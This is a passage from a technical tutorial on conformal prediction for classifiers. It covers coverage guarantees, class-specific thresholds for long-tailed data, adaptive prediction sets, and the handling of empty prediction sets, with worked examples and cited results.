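| 95% | 29 | 1,806 | 7,278 |

Reducing the distance from 1 percentage point to 0.5 takes about four times as many cases, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The numbers depend only on n and α, so a user can choose the calibration sample size before training any classifier.

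Even with 1,000 cases, 48% of calibration samples give coverage slightly below 90%. Someone who wants at least 90% coverage from their own sample, not just on average, can lower the threshold slightly. Using the 88th smallest score instead of the 100th reduces the chance of coverage below 90% to less than 10%. It also raises average coverage to 91.2% and makes the sets larger.

A finite test set adds further variation, and the measured coverage then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points. If the target is 90%, a measured coverage of 88% is therefore not by itself a sign of distribution shift or a programming error, but 80% would be.

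These results need a somewhat stronger assumption than the rank argument, which needs only exchangeability. Suppose a clerk already knows the scores of 20 envelopes, shuffles them and calibrates on the first 19. The envelopes are exchangeable, so the average coverage is still 90%. But the first 19 scores determine the last one, so the coverage for any given calibration sample is either 0 or 100%, and it is 0 in a tenth of all shuffles. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws. Marques obtains the same Beta distribution for an exchangeable sequence that continues indefinitely, which excludes drawing without replacement from a finite set like the 20 envelopes.

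### The cost of a poor classifier

Neither the rank argument nor the Beta distribution depends on the accuracy of p̂. For example, suppose a program assigns each of the ten digits a random number between 0 and 1, regardless of the image. With α = 0.1 and a large calibration sample, the threshold is close to 0.1, and each digit has a 90% chance of entering the set. Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the sets contain nine of the ten digits on average and are unrelated to the image.

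*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) gives a realistic comparison of two classifiers based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. It tests them on eleven image collections, including ImageNet and collections of aircraft, flower and pet images. One classifier used only text descriptions of the classes. The other also learned from labelled images of the task, with half used for training and half for calibration. Both used the LAC score.

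| Classifier | Coverage, target 90% | Average labels | Coverage, target 95% | Average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions only | 90.1% | 4.8 | 95.2% | 7.9 |
| Also trained on labelled images | 90.7% | 2.2 | 95.5% | 3.3 |

The trained classifier needed fewer than half as many labels for nearly the same coverage, even though it had only half as many calibration cases.

### Convergence to the smallest sets

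A better classifier should produce sets closer to the smallest possible ones. Theorem 14 of Sadinle and colleagues bounds the gap for the plug-in rule, and Theorem 16 extends the result to the split-conformal threshold. Let H* be the optimal classifier, which uses the true probabilities and their threshold t, and let Ĥ be its estimated version. Under two conditions, the theorems bound P(Ĥ △ H*), the probability that the true label is in exactly one of the two classifiers' sets.

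The first requires that, for each class, the largest error in the estimated probability, |p̂(y|x) − p(y|x)|, over all inputs x stay below some εₙ, except with a small probability δₙ. An average error below εₙ is not enough.

The second concerns how many cases lie near the threshold. Let G_y(u) be the share of cases of class y whose true-class probability is at most u. For small steps s in either direction, there must be positive constants c₁, c₂ and γ such that

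c₁|s|^γ ≤ |G_y(t + s) − G_y(t)| ≤ c₂|s|^γ.

If the true-class probabilities have a positive and bounded density around t, then γ = 1. The lower bound on the density makes the threshold identifiable. If no case scored between 0.2 and 0.4, for example, every threshold in that range would give the same coverage, so the data would not identify a unique threshold. The upper bound limits how many cases fall near t, where a small error in p̂ can move a label into or out of the set.

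Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − Kδₙ − 1/n,

P(Ĥ △ H*) ≤ c(εₙ^γ + K√(log n / n)),

where K is the number of classes and c is a constant. The first term comes from errors in the estimated probabilities and the second from locating the threshold with a finite sample. The proof shows that t̂ must lie close to t, so the two classifiers can disagree only about labels whose true probability is also close to t. This keeps the difference in average set size small as well. A disputed label is the true one with a probability of about t, so the average number of disputed labels per input is at most roughly P(Ĥ △ H*)/t.

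The first term usually shrinks slowly. For nearest neighbours, Sadinle and colleagues cite an error of order (log n / n)^(1/(2d)) when the inputs effectively vary in d ≥ 3 dimensions and the class probabilities change smoothly. With d = 10, halving εₙ takes more than a million times as much data. Stronger assumptions give faster rates. For example, if a logistic regression with few relevant features is correct, εₙ is of order (log d / n)^(1/4), where d is now the number of features, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

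The second term limits the number of classes, because the bound tends to zero only if K grows more slowly than √(n / log n). With 50,000 cases that square root is about 68, so for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the second term is nearly 15 before multiplying by c, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The second condition is also strict, because it must hold for every class at the same threshold. If all zeros have a true-class probability above 0.9, none of them lies near a threshold of 0.2, and the condition fails even though such a class is the easiest to handle.

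Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a result under weaker conditions, but without a convergence rate. The estimated probabilities need to approach the true ones only on average over inputs, and p(Y|X) must have a continuous distribution. In the limit of large training and calibration samples, the average set size is then no larger than the optimal classifier's, and coverage is at least 1 − α. The finite-sample coverage guarantee requires none of these conditions.

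### Full conformal prediction

Splitting the data has a price, since each labelled case serves either to train the classifier or to set the threshold. Full conformal prediction, the older method, uses every case for both. For a new input x, it tries each candidate label y in turn:

1. Add the pair (x, y) to the n labelled cases and fit the classifier to all n + 1.
2. Compute the true-class scores of all n + 1 cases, treating y as the true label of x.
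3. Keep y unless its score ranks among the k lowest.

The 1998 procedure of Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik refitted a support-vector machine for each possible digit y, with the new case added to the training data under that label. The scores come from training data, but the rank argument still applies because, when y is the true label, all n + 1 cases are exchangeable and the classifier has treated them alike. The fits with wrong labels affect only the size of the set. The fitting method must give the same result whatever the order of the cases, which split conformal prediction does not require.

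The cost is one fit per candidate label for every new input, or 1,000 fits for a single ImageNet photograph. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu estimated that this would take about 500 seconds per image with ordinary iterative training, even when only the last layer of the classifier is refitted. At that speed, 50,000 images would take more than nine months. They reduced the time in two steps:

- They replaced iterative training with linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a cloud of points around a centre. Adding one case changes this model by a short formula, so there is no need to refit it from scratch. The time fell to about 0.33 seconds per image.
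- They first ran a cheap split-conformal classifier based on text descriptions, with an error level of 0.5%, and applied the full method only to the labels that survived. A husky is easy to confuse with a malamute but not with a toaster, so most labels drop out at once. The time fell to about 30 milliseconds.

The error levels of the two stages add up, so a total of 10% leaves 9.5% for the full method. At a 90% target, averaged over the eleven collections, the results were:

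| Method | Coverage | Average labels | Median labels | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 90.7% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 64.0% |
| Full | 90.1% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 69.3% |
| Full, after removing unlikely labels | 90.7% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 68.1% |

Full conformal prediction gave more single labels but did not reduce the average set size, because its sets for difficult images were larger. Its coverage also varied less from one calibration sample to the next, but this stability is not a general property of the method. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which full conformal prediction has zero coverage on a set of calibration samples that occurs with probability close to α. The score is contrived, but it shows that no Beta-type guarantee can hold for every score.

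The fast version also loses part of the formal guarantee. To keep the calculation stable, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu add a correction that they compute once from the calibration data and do not update for each candidate label, so the classifier no longer treats the new case exactly like the others. They found negligible differences from an exact calculation, but with an average of only four labelled images per class, the full method's coverage fell slightly below its target.

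## Coverage for each class and for each input

Split conformal prediction guarantees only total coverage. Coverage for some classes and inputs can be much lower than the target, even when new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. In the example with three inputs, a threshold of 0.30 gives a total coverage of 85% but only 75% for input 3. Coverage differs even more between classes, at 100% for class a, 89% for class b and 0% for class c.

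Sadinle and colleagues warned about this problem in their original paper. In their Example 3, one class makes up 95% of the cases and the other 5%. The input is a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around −1 in the common class and around 1 in the rare class. At a total coverage of 95%, the smallest sets contain the true label for 98.7% of the common class but only 24% of the rare class. The rare class is so infrequent that even an input of 1, the centre of its distribution, comes from the common class 72% of the time. The set for that input therefore contains only the common label.

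### A threshold for each class

Sadinle and colleagues also solved the problem with a separate error level α_y for each class. By their Theorem 6, the optimal classifier is

H(x) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ t_y},

where each threshold t_y gives class y a coverage of exactly 1 − α_y. No other classifier with these error levels has a lower ambiguity. The same classifier also minimises, for every label at once, the probability that the label appears in the set of a case from another class.

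The proof treats each label separately. Ambiguity is the sum over all labels of P(y ∈ H(X)), the probability that label y is in the set. If π_y is the frequency of class y, then

P(y ∈ H(X)) = π_y · P(y ∈ H(X) | Y = y) + (1 − π_y) · P(y ∈ H(X) | Y ≠ y).

The coverage target fixes the first term, so only the second remains to be minimised. This is a hypothesis test. The hypothesis is that the case belongs to class y, the alternative is that it belongs to another class, and the test may reject a true hypothesis with probability α_y. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test rejects the inputs with the lowest likelihood ratio,

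p(x | Y = y) / p(x | Y ≠ y) = [p(y|x) / (1 − p(y|x))] · [(1 − π_y) / π_y].

The last factor is the same for every input, so the ratio rises with p(y|x), and a cut-off on the ratio is also a cut-off on p(y|x).

In the example with two normal distributions, 95% coverage for each class requires thresholds of 0.84 for the common label and 0.014 for the rare one, so the rare label enters the set once its probability reaches 1.4%. Ambiguity rises from 0.98 to 1.31. The first figure is below 1 because some inputs receive an empty set. In the example with three inputs, a target of at least 85% coverage for each class gives thresholds of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 for a, b and c. Inputs 2 and 3 then receive all three labels, and ambiguity rises from 1.67 to 2.33.

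The user calibrates each class's threshold by applying the usual procedure within that class. For class y, this means sorting the true-class scores of the n_y calibration cases with that label and taking the k_y-th smallest, where k_y = ⌊α_y(n_y + 1)⌋. The rank argument still works because a new case of class y is exchangeable with the calibration cases of class y. The true label of a new input is unknown, so the classifier compares each label's estimated probability with that label's own threshold. If coverage is at least 90% in every class, total coverage is also at least 90%, even if the class frequencies change.

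### How much data each class needs

This guarantee requires setting each class's threshold from its own n_y calibration cases instead of all n. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, a class needs about 1/α calibration cases, or its label enters every set. The minimum of 9 cases at an error level of 0.1, or 99 at 0.01, now applies to each class separately, so a user who wants a stricter error level for a dangerous but rare disease may have too few cases.

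Even a class with the minimum number of calibration cases has unreliable coverage. With 9 cases and an error level of 0.1, the threshold is the lowest of the nine scores, and coverage for that class follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution. Coverage falls below 80% for 13% of calibration sets of this size. By Marques's figures, a class needs 128 cases for coverage within 5 percentage points of a 90% target. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it would need 128,000 labelled images, more than twice the size of its validation set. The postal digits meet this requirement more easily, with about 240 calibration images per digit on average.

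Convergence to the smallest sets, by contrast, is easier in some respects when each class has its own threshold. The bound of Sadinle and colleagues for a single threshold grows with the number of classes K, but their bound for each class's region does not. The class-specific bound also requires a suitable number of cases only around that class's threshold, so a class no longer violates the condition merely because it is easy to recognise.

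### Long-tailed data

Many collections have a long tail, meaning a large number of classes with very few cases each. An early test on this kind of data at scale came from Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*. They used PlantNet-300k, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. They calibrated on 31,118 images and tested on as many, with a coverage target of 90%. The results for a ResNet-152 network with the LAC score were:

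| | Total coverage | Coverage averaged over species | Average labels | Species below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.899 | 0.505 | 1.46 | 774 |
| A threshold for each species | 0.920 | 0.676 | 12.66 | 460 |

With one threshold, total coverage was on target, but coverage averaged only about 50% across species. Two transformer networks gave similar averages, 54.1% and 46.1%. Separate thresholds raised the average, but it was still well below 90%, and they required more than eight times as many labels.

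Kasa and Taylor attribute the remaining violations to the small number of images per species, which makes coverage vary widely. This explains part of the last column. If a species has a true coverage of 90% and five test images, at least one is missed 41% of the time, and the species then counts as a violation. But variation alone can't explain an average coverage of 0.676, because the guarantee puts expected coverage at 90% or more for every species, and random deviations should largely cancel over 1,081 species.

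A likelier cause is how Kasa and Taylor handle species with too few calibration images. They take each species' threshold from a quantile of its own scores, so the threshold apparently can't fall below the species' lowest score. Expected coverage is then 50% with one calibration image and 80% with four. To meet the guarantee, the classifier would have to include such a species in every set.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon did include them in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, and the average set on the same collection then contained 780 species. They used a different network, ResNet-50, and a somewhat smaller calibration sample, but neither is likely to explain a sixtyfold difference. The guarantee can therefore hold for every species in this collection, but a list of 780 species is useless to someone trying to identify a plant.

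### Compromises for rare classes

Ding and her co-authors looked for a compromise between these extremes. Their first method keeps a single threshold but applies it to p̂(y|x)/p̂(y), an estimate of the ratio that is optimal for macro-coverage. They call this score prevalence-adjusted softmax and take p̂(y) from the training data. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.01 to a species that makes up one in 10,000 images, and 0.9 to a species that makes up one in ten. The first species scores 100 and the second scores 9, so the rare species enters the set first. At a 90% target for total coverage, the results on PlantNet-300k were:

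| Method | Average labels | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, LAC | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, prevalence-adjusted | 2.57 | 180 |
| A threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

One extra label per image more than halved the number of badly covered species. The individual counts are imprecise because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images, but averages over species were similar on a reduced version of the data with 100 test images for each remaining species. For this score, the calibration guarantees only total coverage, not any level of coverage averaged over species or for a particular species.

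A weighted version multiplies each class's score by the importance of that class. Thirty-three of the 1,081 species are threatened or close to it, and Ding and colleagues gave them up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. Coverage of these species rose. The average set grew only slightly and the other species lost no discernible coverage, probably because so few species were given extra weight.

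The second method, Interp-Q, starts from the class thresholds and moves each one a little towards the common threshold. Suppose the common threshold is a probability of 0.2 and a rare species has a threshold of zero for lack of data. With 99% of the weight on the species' own threshold, the new threshold is 0.002. This is enough to remove most species from most sets, because networks give nearly every species a probability close to zero. The average set shrank from 780 labels to 7.6, and on iNaturalist-2018, which has 8,142 classes, from 7,430 to 55.8.

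The guarantee for Interp-Q is weaker, with total coverage of at least 1 − 2α. The new threshold lies between the two old ones, so whenever it excludes the true label, at least one of the old thresholds would have excluded it too. Each of these errors has probability at most α. Ding and colleagues built an artificial case in which coverage comes close to this bound, but on both image collections it stayed near 1 − α.

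They also simulated two people choosing a label from the set. One always recognises the true label if it is there, and the other picks at random. Separate thresholds worked well only for the first person, because the sets could contain hundreds of species and a random choice from that many is almost always wrong. The prevalence-adjusted score worked for both, and it gave more equal results across species than a single LAC threshold.

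Another approach is to share calibration data between classes. An earlier method by Ding and others groups classes with similar score distributions and sets one threshold per group. It does little for the rarest classes, because it can't assign them to a group and uses the common threshold instead. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* divides the classes more coarsely, into frequent and rare ones, and compares the coverage of the two groups under the standard method and a new one called TACP.

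### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

A class recurs in the calibration data, but a particular photograph usually doesn't. For inputs with a continuous distribution, Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee input-conditional coverage for every possible distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which works as follows for digits and a 90% target:

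1. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every image, whatever the distribution. Choose any image x and any digit, say 7.
2. Change the distribution slightly. With a probability of one in a million, the next case is exactly the image x with the label 7. Otherwise it comes from the original distribution.
3. The original distribution has zero probability of producing exactly x. Under the changed distribution, x is therefore always a 7, and the method has to include 7 in the set for x at least 90% of the time.
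4. A sample of 1,000 labelled cases contains the planted image with a probability of at most 0.1%. The method can hardly ever tell the two distributions apart, so it has to include 7 at least 89.9% of the time under the original distribution too.
5. The planted image can be as improbable as we like, so the 89.9% becomes 90%.

Since x and 7 were arbitrary, every digit has to be in the set for every image at least 90% of the time. The sets then contain at least nine of the ten digits on average, as they did for the program that assigned random numbers to digits. This holds for every continuous distribution of inputs, even those where the digits are easy to tell apart, because the guarantee must also hold under other distributions that the data can't rule out. Sadinle and colleagues say this forces the classifier to return all K labels. Strictly, a rule that returns all labels 90% of the time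 and none otherwise would also satisfy the guarantee, but it is equally useless.

The result still applies in practice to digital images, even though they have only finitely many possible pixel values and so are not continuous. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Duchi and others extended it in 2024 to distributions in which each input has a very small probability. In the example with three inputs, however, each input recurs often, so a user could calibrate a separate threshold for each and obtain a valid guarantee.

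For other data, the user can divide the inputs into a few groups and calibrate within each group. For example, a post office could set one threshold for each sorting office. Each group again needs about 1/α cases, and the user must define the groups without looking at the calibration data. The guarantee then holds on average within each office, but not for a particular style of handwriting there.

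A stronger guarantee would be 90% coverage in every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of cases, without naming the groups in advance. A simple way to get this is to lower the total error level to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, because even if all the errors fell within one such group, its error rate would be at most 10%. However, this makes the sets much larger, and for numerical predictions Angelopoulos and colleagues show that essentially no method can do better without assumptions about the distribution.

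### Adaptive prediction sets

The impossibility result rules out a guarantee, but a method designed for even coverage can still achieve it when the estimated probabilities are good. If the true probabilities were known, the smallest set with at least 85% coverage for an input would contain its most probable labels, added in order until their probabilities sum to at least 0.85. In the example with three inputs, this gives {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, with an ambiguity of 2, compared with 1.67 for LAC.

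Adaptive prediction sets (APS) apply this idea to estimated probabilities. Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced them in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020). Let p̂₍₁₎(x) ≥ p̂₍₂₎(x) ≥ … be the estimated probabilities for input x in descending order, and let L_y be the rank of label y. The APS score is the sum of the probabilities down to that label:

s(x, y) = p̂₍₁₎(x) + … + p̂₍L_y₎(x).

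The classifier keeps every label with s(x, y) ≤ q̂, and the user sets q̂ from the calibration data in the same way as for the score 1 − p̂(y|x). The rank argument doesn't depend on the choice of score, so total coverage is again at least 1 − α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use a variant that leaves out the label's own probability and sums only those of more probable labels. In the example, the scores are then:

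| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Keeping the labels with scores below 0.85 gives the sets with at least 85% coverage for every input. But calibration sets the cut-off by total coverage, and a cut-off of 0.60 is enough for 85% in total. This cut-off excludes label c for input 3, and APS returns the same sets as LAC, with 75% coverage for that input. To get at least 85% for every input, the user has to aim for higher total coverage, here up to 93.3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the general point that a set can't include part of a label, so reaching a given coverage for every input usually means higher coverage in total.

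A weakness of APS appears when there are many classes. Suppose a network gives 0.80 to the top label of a photograph and spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over 999 others. With a cut-off of 0.90, APS returns 500 labels, almost all of them with a probability of 0.0002. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which Angelopoulos, Bates, Malik and Jordan proposed, add a penalty for low-ranked labels:

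s(x, y) = p̂₍₁₎(x) + … + p̂₍L_y₎(x) + λ · max(0, L_y − k_reg).

The first k_reg labels carry no penalty, and the penalty grows by λ with each rank after that. Kasa and Taylor used λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 5 for their ResNets. With these values and the same cut-off, the set for the photograph shrinks from 500 labels to 14. Users can adjust both parameters to control how strongly the method discourages large sets (*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*).

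### The case for each rule

Kasa and Taylor also compared the three scores using one threshold for all classes. The table gives their results for ResNet-152 at a 90% coverage target. All three scores met the target for overall coverage on both datasets.

| Score | ImageNet: average labels | PlantNet-300k: average labels | PlantNet-300k: coverage averaged over species |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 1.79 | 1.46 | 0.505 |
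| RAPS | 2.98 | 2.15 | 0.610 |
| APS | 6.37 | 3.67 | 0.648 |

LAC returned the smallest sets, as it was designed to. APS returned two and a half to three and a half times as many labels, and with DeiT-S, a small transformer network, it averaged 90.5 labels on ImageNet. APS covered rare species better, although it was designed to improve coverage for each input rather than each class. This is probably because photographs of rare species tend to be difficult for the network, and APS gives difficult inputs more labels. These figures compare the scores at equal total coverage, not at equal set size. A LAC user willing to accept an average of 3.67 labels could lower the threshold and also cover more rare species.

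Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a result for APS that resembles the one for LAC. As the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, APS approaches the smallest sets that reach a given coverage for nearly every input. The result depends on accurate probabilities, and calibration can't make up for inaccurate ones. Suppose again that the classifier is overconfident about input 3 and estimates 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. At a 90% target, APS adds b for input 1 and c for input 2. Coverage is then 98% and 100% for those inputs but remains at 75% for input 3, the one that needed a larger set. LAC returns the same sets, so APS offers no protection against overconfidence here.

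Overconfidence of this kind motivates *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*. It describes two images for which a network gave its top label probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. The first prediction was right, but for the second, harder image, the true label ranked only 27th. The network's raw scores, before they were converted to probabilities, separated the images much better. Their negative free energy, a summary of the scores, was 32.5 for the first image and 14.1 for the second.

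The proposed method multiplies each APS or RAPS score by an increasing function of this number. This is equivalent to using a stricter cut-off for familiar inputs and a looser one for unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the method reduced the average RAPS set from 8.2 labels to 6.2 at 95% coverage, but made no difference at 90%. It still guarantees overall coverage, but coverage for a particular input depends on how well the free energy tracks that input's difficulty.

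LAC is the better choice when the aim is to minimize the number of labels someone has to check and all errors count equally. If a few known classes matter individually and each has enough calibration cases, separate thresholds are preferable because only they guarantee coverage for a particular class. The argument for APS or RAPS is strongest when people use set size to judge how difficult a case is. With LAC, a small set can mean either that the case is easy or that no second label reached the common threshold. For input 3, for example, a threshold of 0.40 returns only {a}, although a is wrong 60% of the time.

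## Empty prediction sets

LAC returns an empty set when none of an input's labels reaches the threshold. Sadinle and colleagues call the region of such inputs the null region. An empty set always misses the true label, but it adds nothing to the ambiguity. If the user permits more errors than the classifier needs to make, LAC minimizes ambiguity by dropping labels until some inputs have none.

In the earlier example with two normal distributions, where one class makes up 95% of cases, returning the more probable label for every input would give 96% coverage. The target is only 95%, so the optimal rule removes the least probable of these labels until coverage falls to that level, which gives a threshold of about 0.62. Inputs between about 1.24 and 1.71 get an empty set because neither label reaches this threshold. They make up 1.7% of cases, so the ambiguity is 0.98. They include the input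 for which both labels have a probability of 1/2, where a user would want to see both labels but LAC returns neither.

### When empty sets can occur

With a separate threshold t_y for each class, an input x gets an empty set when p(y|x) < t_y for every label y. The probabilities sum to 1, so this can happen only if the thresholds sum to more than 1. For the abalone data, 90% coverage in each age group gave thresholds of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.22. These sum to 0.65, so every animal received at least one label.

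With two classes, a classifier can produce empty sets or sets with both labels, but not both kinds. An input gets both labels only if p(1|x) ≥ t₁ and p(2|x) ≥ t₂, which requires t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1. It gets neither label only if both probabilities are below their thresholds, which requires t₁ + t₂ > 1. With three classes, the same thresholds can produce both kinds. At a common threshold of 0.4, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give two labels, while probabilities of 1/3 each give none.

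Sadinle and colleagues illustrate this in their Example 7, with three equally frequent classes that are normally distributed in the plane. The classes are centred at (0, 3.5), (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and have different spreads. (The paper prints the third centre as (0, 2); the coordinates here are those in MAPIE's version of the example.) As the coverage target for each class rises, the sets change as follows:

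| Coverage of each class | Empty sets | Sets with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Between all three regions | None |
| 90% | In a smaller area | Some |
| 95% | None | More |

MAPIE found the same pattern with a single threshold for all classes, and its empty sets lay along the borders between classes.

A high coverage target does not always prevent empty sets. In the synthetic data that Sadinle and colleagues used for the comparison with the reject option, one class was so well separated from the others that its threshold was 0.99 at 95% coverage. A null region remained even at 98% coverage for each class. They interpret such regions as a sign that the user could use a stricter error level.

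### Filling the null region with single labels

The simplest remedy is to give every input in the null region one label from an ordinary classifier, usually the most probable label. Coverage can't fall, because the other sets stay the same. Sadinle and colleagues prove (Theorem 8) that the resulting classifier's ambiguity is between Ã and Ã + P(N), where Ã is the lowest ambiguity of any classifier that meets the coverage targets without empty sets, and P(N) is the probability of the null region.

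The proof takes two steps. Filling adds one label to each empty set, so it raises the optimal classifier's ambiguity by exactly P(N). Before filling, its ambiguity was at most Ã, because it is the solution to the same problem without the requirement that no set be empty.

With two classes, the filled classifier's ambiguity is exactly Ã. If there is a null region, no input gets both labels, so after filling every input has exactly one label, the minimum for a classifier without empty sets. In the example with two normal distributions, filling with the more probable label raises ambiguity from 0.98 to 1 and coverage from 95% to 96%.

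Theorem 8 holds for any choice of label, however poor. Lei's 2014 method for two classes filled the null region with an arbitrary class. In Example 7 at 80% coverage, a user could give every input in the null region the same arbitrary label, and the ambiguity would still be 1, the lowest possible value. Some of these inputs are about equally likely to belong to two or three classes, and a single label hides this. Filling is therefore adequate only for someone who needs coverage and a nonempty answer but doesn't need to find the doubtful cases.

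Another approach counts an empty set as having one label, so removing a set's last label no longer reduces its measured size. Vovk and colleagues studied this "labels beyond the first" measure. It makes empty sets less likely but does not rule them out. If single-label sets already meet the target, a classifier with some empty sets scores as well as one without.

### Accretive completion

Sadinle and colleagues prefer a method that they call accretive completion. It lowers the class thresholds gradually, so an input in the null region can receive more than one label. The user chooses a small step size ε, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

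1. Start from the thresholds that give each class its required coverage. If they sum to at most 1, stop.
2. For each class, calculate what the ambiguity would be if its threshold fell by ε times its starting value and the others stayed the same. Skip any class whose threshold would reach zero.
3. Lower the threshold of the class for which this ambiguity is smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the thresholds sum to at most 1.

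In practice, the ambiguity in step 2 is the average prediction set size over the calibration inputs. Since thresholds never rise, the finite-sample coverage guarantee for each class still holds. The final classifier also has the smallest sets for its final coverage levels, which may be well above the original targets.

On the synthetic data at 95% coverage, the algorithm lowered the threshold of the well-separated class from 0.99 to 0.206 and hardly changed the other two. This filled most of the null region without creating much overlap, and the final ambiguity was 1.028. For 150 iris flowers of three species at 98% coverage, the algorithm lowered the thresholds from 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660 to 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411. Every flower then received one label, except one on the border between two species, which received both. Sadinle and colleagues had fitted the classifier to these same flowers,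 so the result is weak evidence about new ones.

The method is inefficient in two ways. It chooses the best single step each time, which may not lead to the best final thresholds. It also continues until the thresholds sum to 1, even if no empty sets remain before then. Sadinle and colleagues left open whether their convergence results extend to the completed classifier.

With a single threshold for all classes, no search is needed. By their Lemma 13, the best threshold that excludes empty sets is the smaller of t_α and 1/K. At least one of the K probabilities is 1/K or more, so every input keeps a label. A threshold above 1/K would give an empty set to any input whose K labels are equally probable. The abalone threshold of 0.217 was already below 1/3, so it needed no change.

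With 1,000 classes, however, the limit is 0.001. If a network gives 0.5 to its top label and spreads the rest evenly over 400 others, each of those gets 0.00125, so the set contains 401 labels. Sadinle and colleagues therefore recommend class-specific thresholds when there are many classes. Accretive completion still requires these thresholds to sum to at most 1, so with 1,000 classes they average at most 0.001. Filling each empty set with the top label adds only one label and is likely to be more practical at that scale.

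### The postal digits

The largest test of accretive completion used the US postal digits. With ten nearest neighbours and a 95% target for each digit, the thresholds summed to more than 1 and some test images received empty sets. Sadinle and colleagues therefore applied accretive completion, then compared the completed classifier, which had 98% coverage and an ambiguity of 1.27, with the reject option.

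The ten final thresholds had to average at most 0.1. For at least one digit, and probably for most, a single neighbour with that label was therefore enough to put it in the set. This helps explain why the sets were larger than the 95% target required. The pairs of digits that appeared together most often were:

| Pair | Sets containing both |
|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 109 |
| 3 and 8 | 70 |
| 4 and 9 | 55 |
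| 5 and 8 | 43 |

Nearly half of the 234 sets with a 5 also contained a 3. No set contained both 1 and 7, or both 6 and 9.

Some images received several labels only after completion. Sadinle and colleagues show examples and note that many are hard even for a person to read, a difficulty that a single label would have hidden. They do not report the ambiguity before completion or after simple filling, so the experiment does not show how many extra labels it took to reveal this difficulty.

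### Two readings of an empty set

Sadinle and colleagues note that an empty set can mean the input is unlike anything in the training data, and suggest that a cluster of inputs with empty sets might be a new class. But an empty set can also result from a loose error level, as in the example with two normal distributions, where every input came from a known class.

In the second case, empty sets are useful because they show the user where some of the errors are. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) gives an example in which the error level is 20% and 20% of the sets are empty. The empty sets then account for nearly all the expected errors, so most of the remaining sets should be correct. Vovk and colleagues therefore call an empty set "superefficient", whereas a set with several labels is inefficient.

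An empty set alone does not show whether an input comes from an unknown class. Suppose 1% of inputs come from unknown classes and 40% of these get empty sets, compared with 4% of ordinary inputs. Then only about 9% of the empty sets come from unknown classes. The total share of empty sets is better evidence of distribution shift. Without shift, it cannot exceed the error rate, so 15% empty sets at an error level of 5% would suggest that the data have changed, though not which inputs are unfamiliar.

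*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) points out that LAC is also poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Class probabilities measure how likely each known class is relative to the others, not how rare the input is. LAC is most likely to return an empty set when all classes are equally probable, which is when it should list them all. An input far from the training data can still have one label with a probability near 1.

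In an example from astronomy, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, trained a network to sort the spectra of short-lived events into seven classes and tested it on 289 spectra from other classes. The network classified ten of 11 blazars, a type of active galaxy, as cataclysmic variables, which are binary stars. For one blazar, it gave this label a probability of 0.927, and an adaptive prediction set at an error level of 5% contained only that label. A separate anomaly detector, which used the network's internal representation of the spectrum, flagged this blazar.

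*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* describes a similar arrangement in which an outlier detector screens each input before it reaches the conformal classifier. For cases where no detector is available, the paper proposes free-energy scores, which tend to give unfamiliar inputs large sets rather than empty ones.

### Prediction sets that detect outliers

Hechtlinger and colleagues replaced p(y|x) with p(x|y), the density of the input within each class. The set includes a label if the input is typical enough of that class, so an input that resembles no class gets an empty set. Calibrating within each class still guarantees coverage. They tested the method on ImageNet, using features from a pre-trained network. All 100 images of random noise received empty sets at an error level of 1%, and so did all 11 Jackson Pollock paintings at an error level of 50%. An ordinary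 network gave seven of the paintings a label such as "ant" or "spider web" with a probability above 0.5.

The sets for ordinary photographs were much less useful. At 50% coverage, they contained 2.7 labels on average, and 25% were empty. In Kasa and Taylor's test with a different network, LAC sets averaged only 1.79 labels at 90% coverage. The high share of empty sets also weakens some of the evidence. A photograph of a boxing match, which is not an ImageNet class, received an empty set at an error level of 55%, but at least a quarter of ordinary photographs would too.

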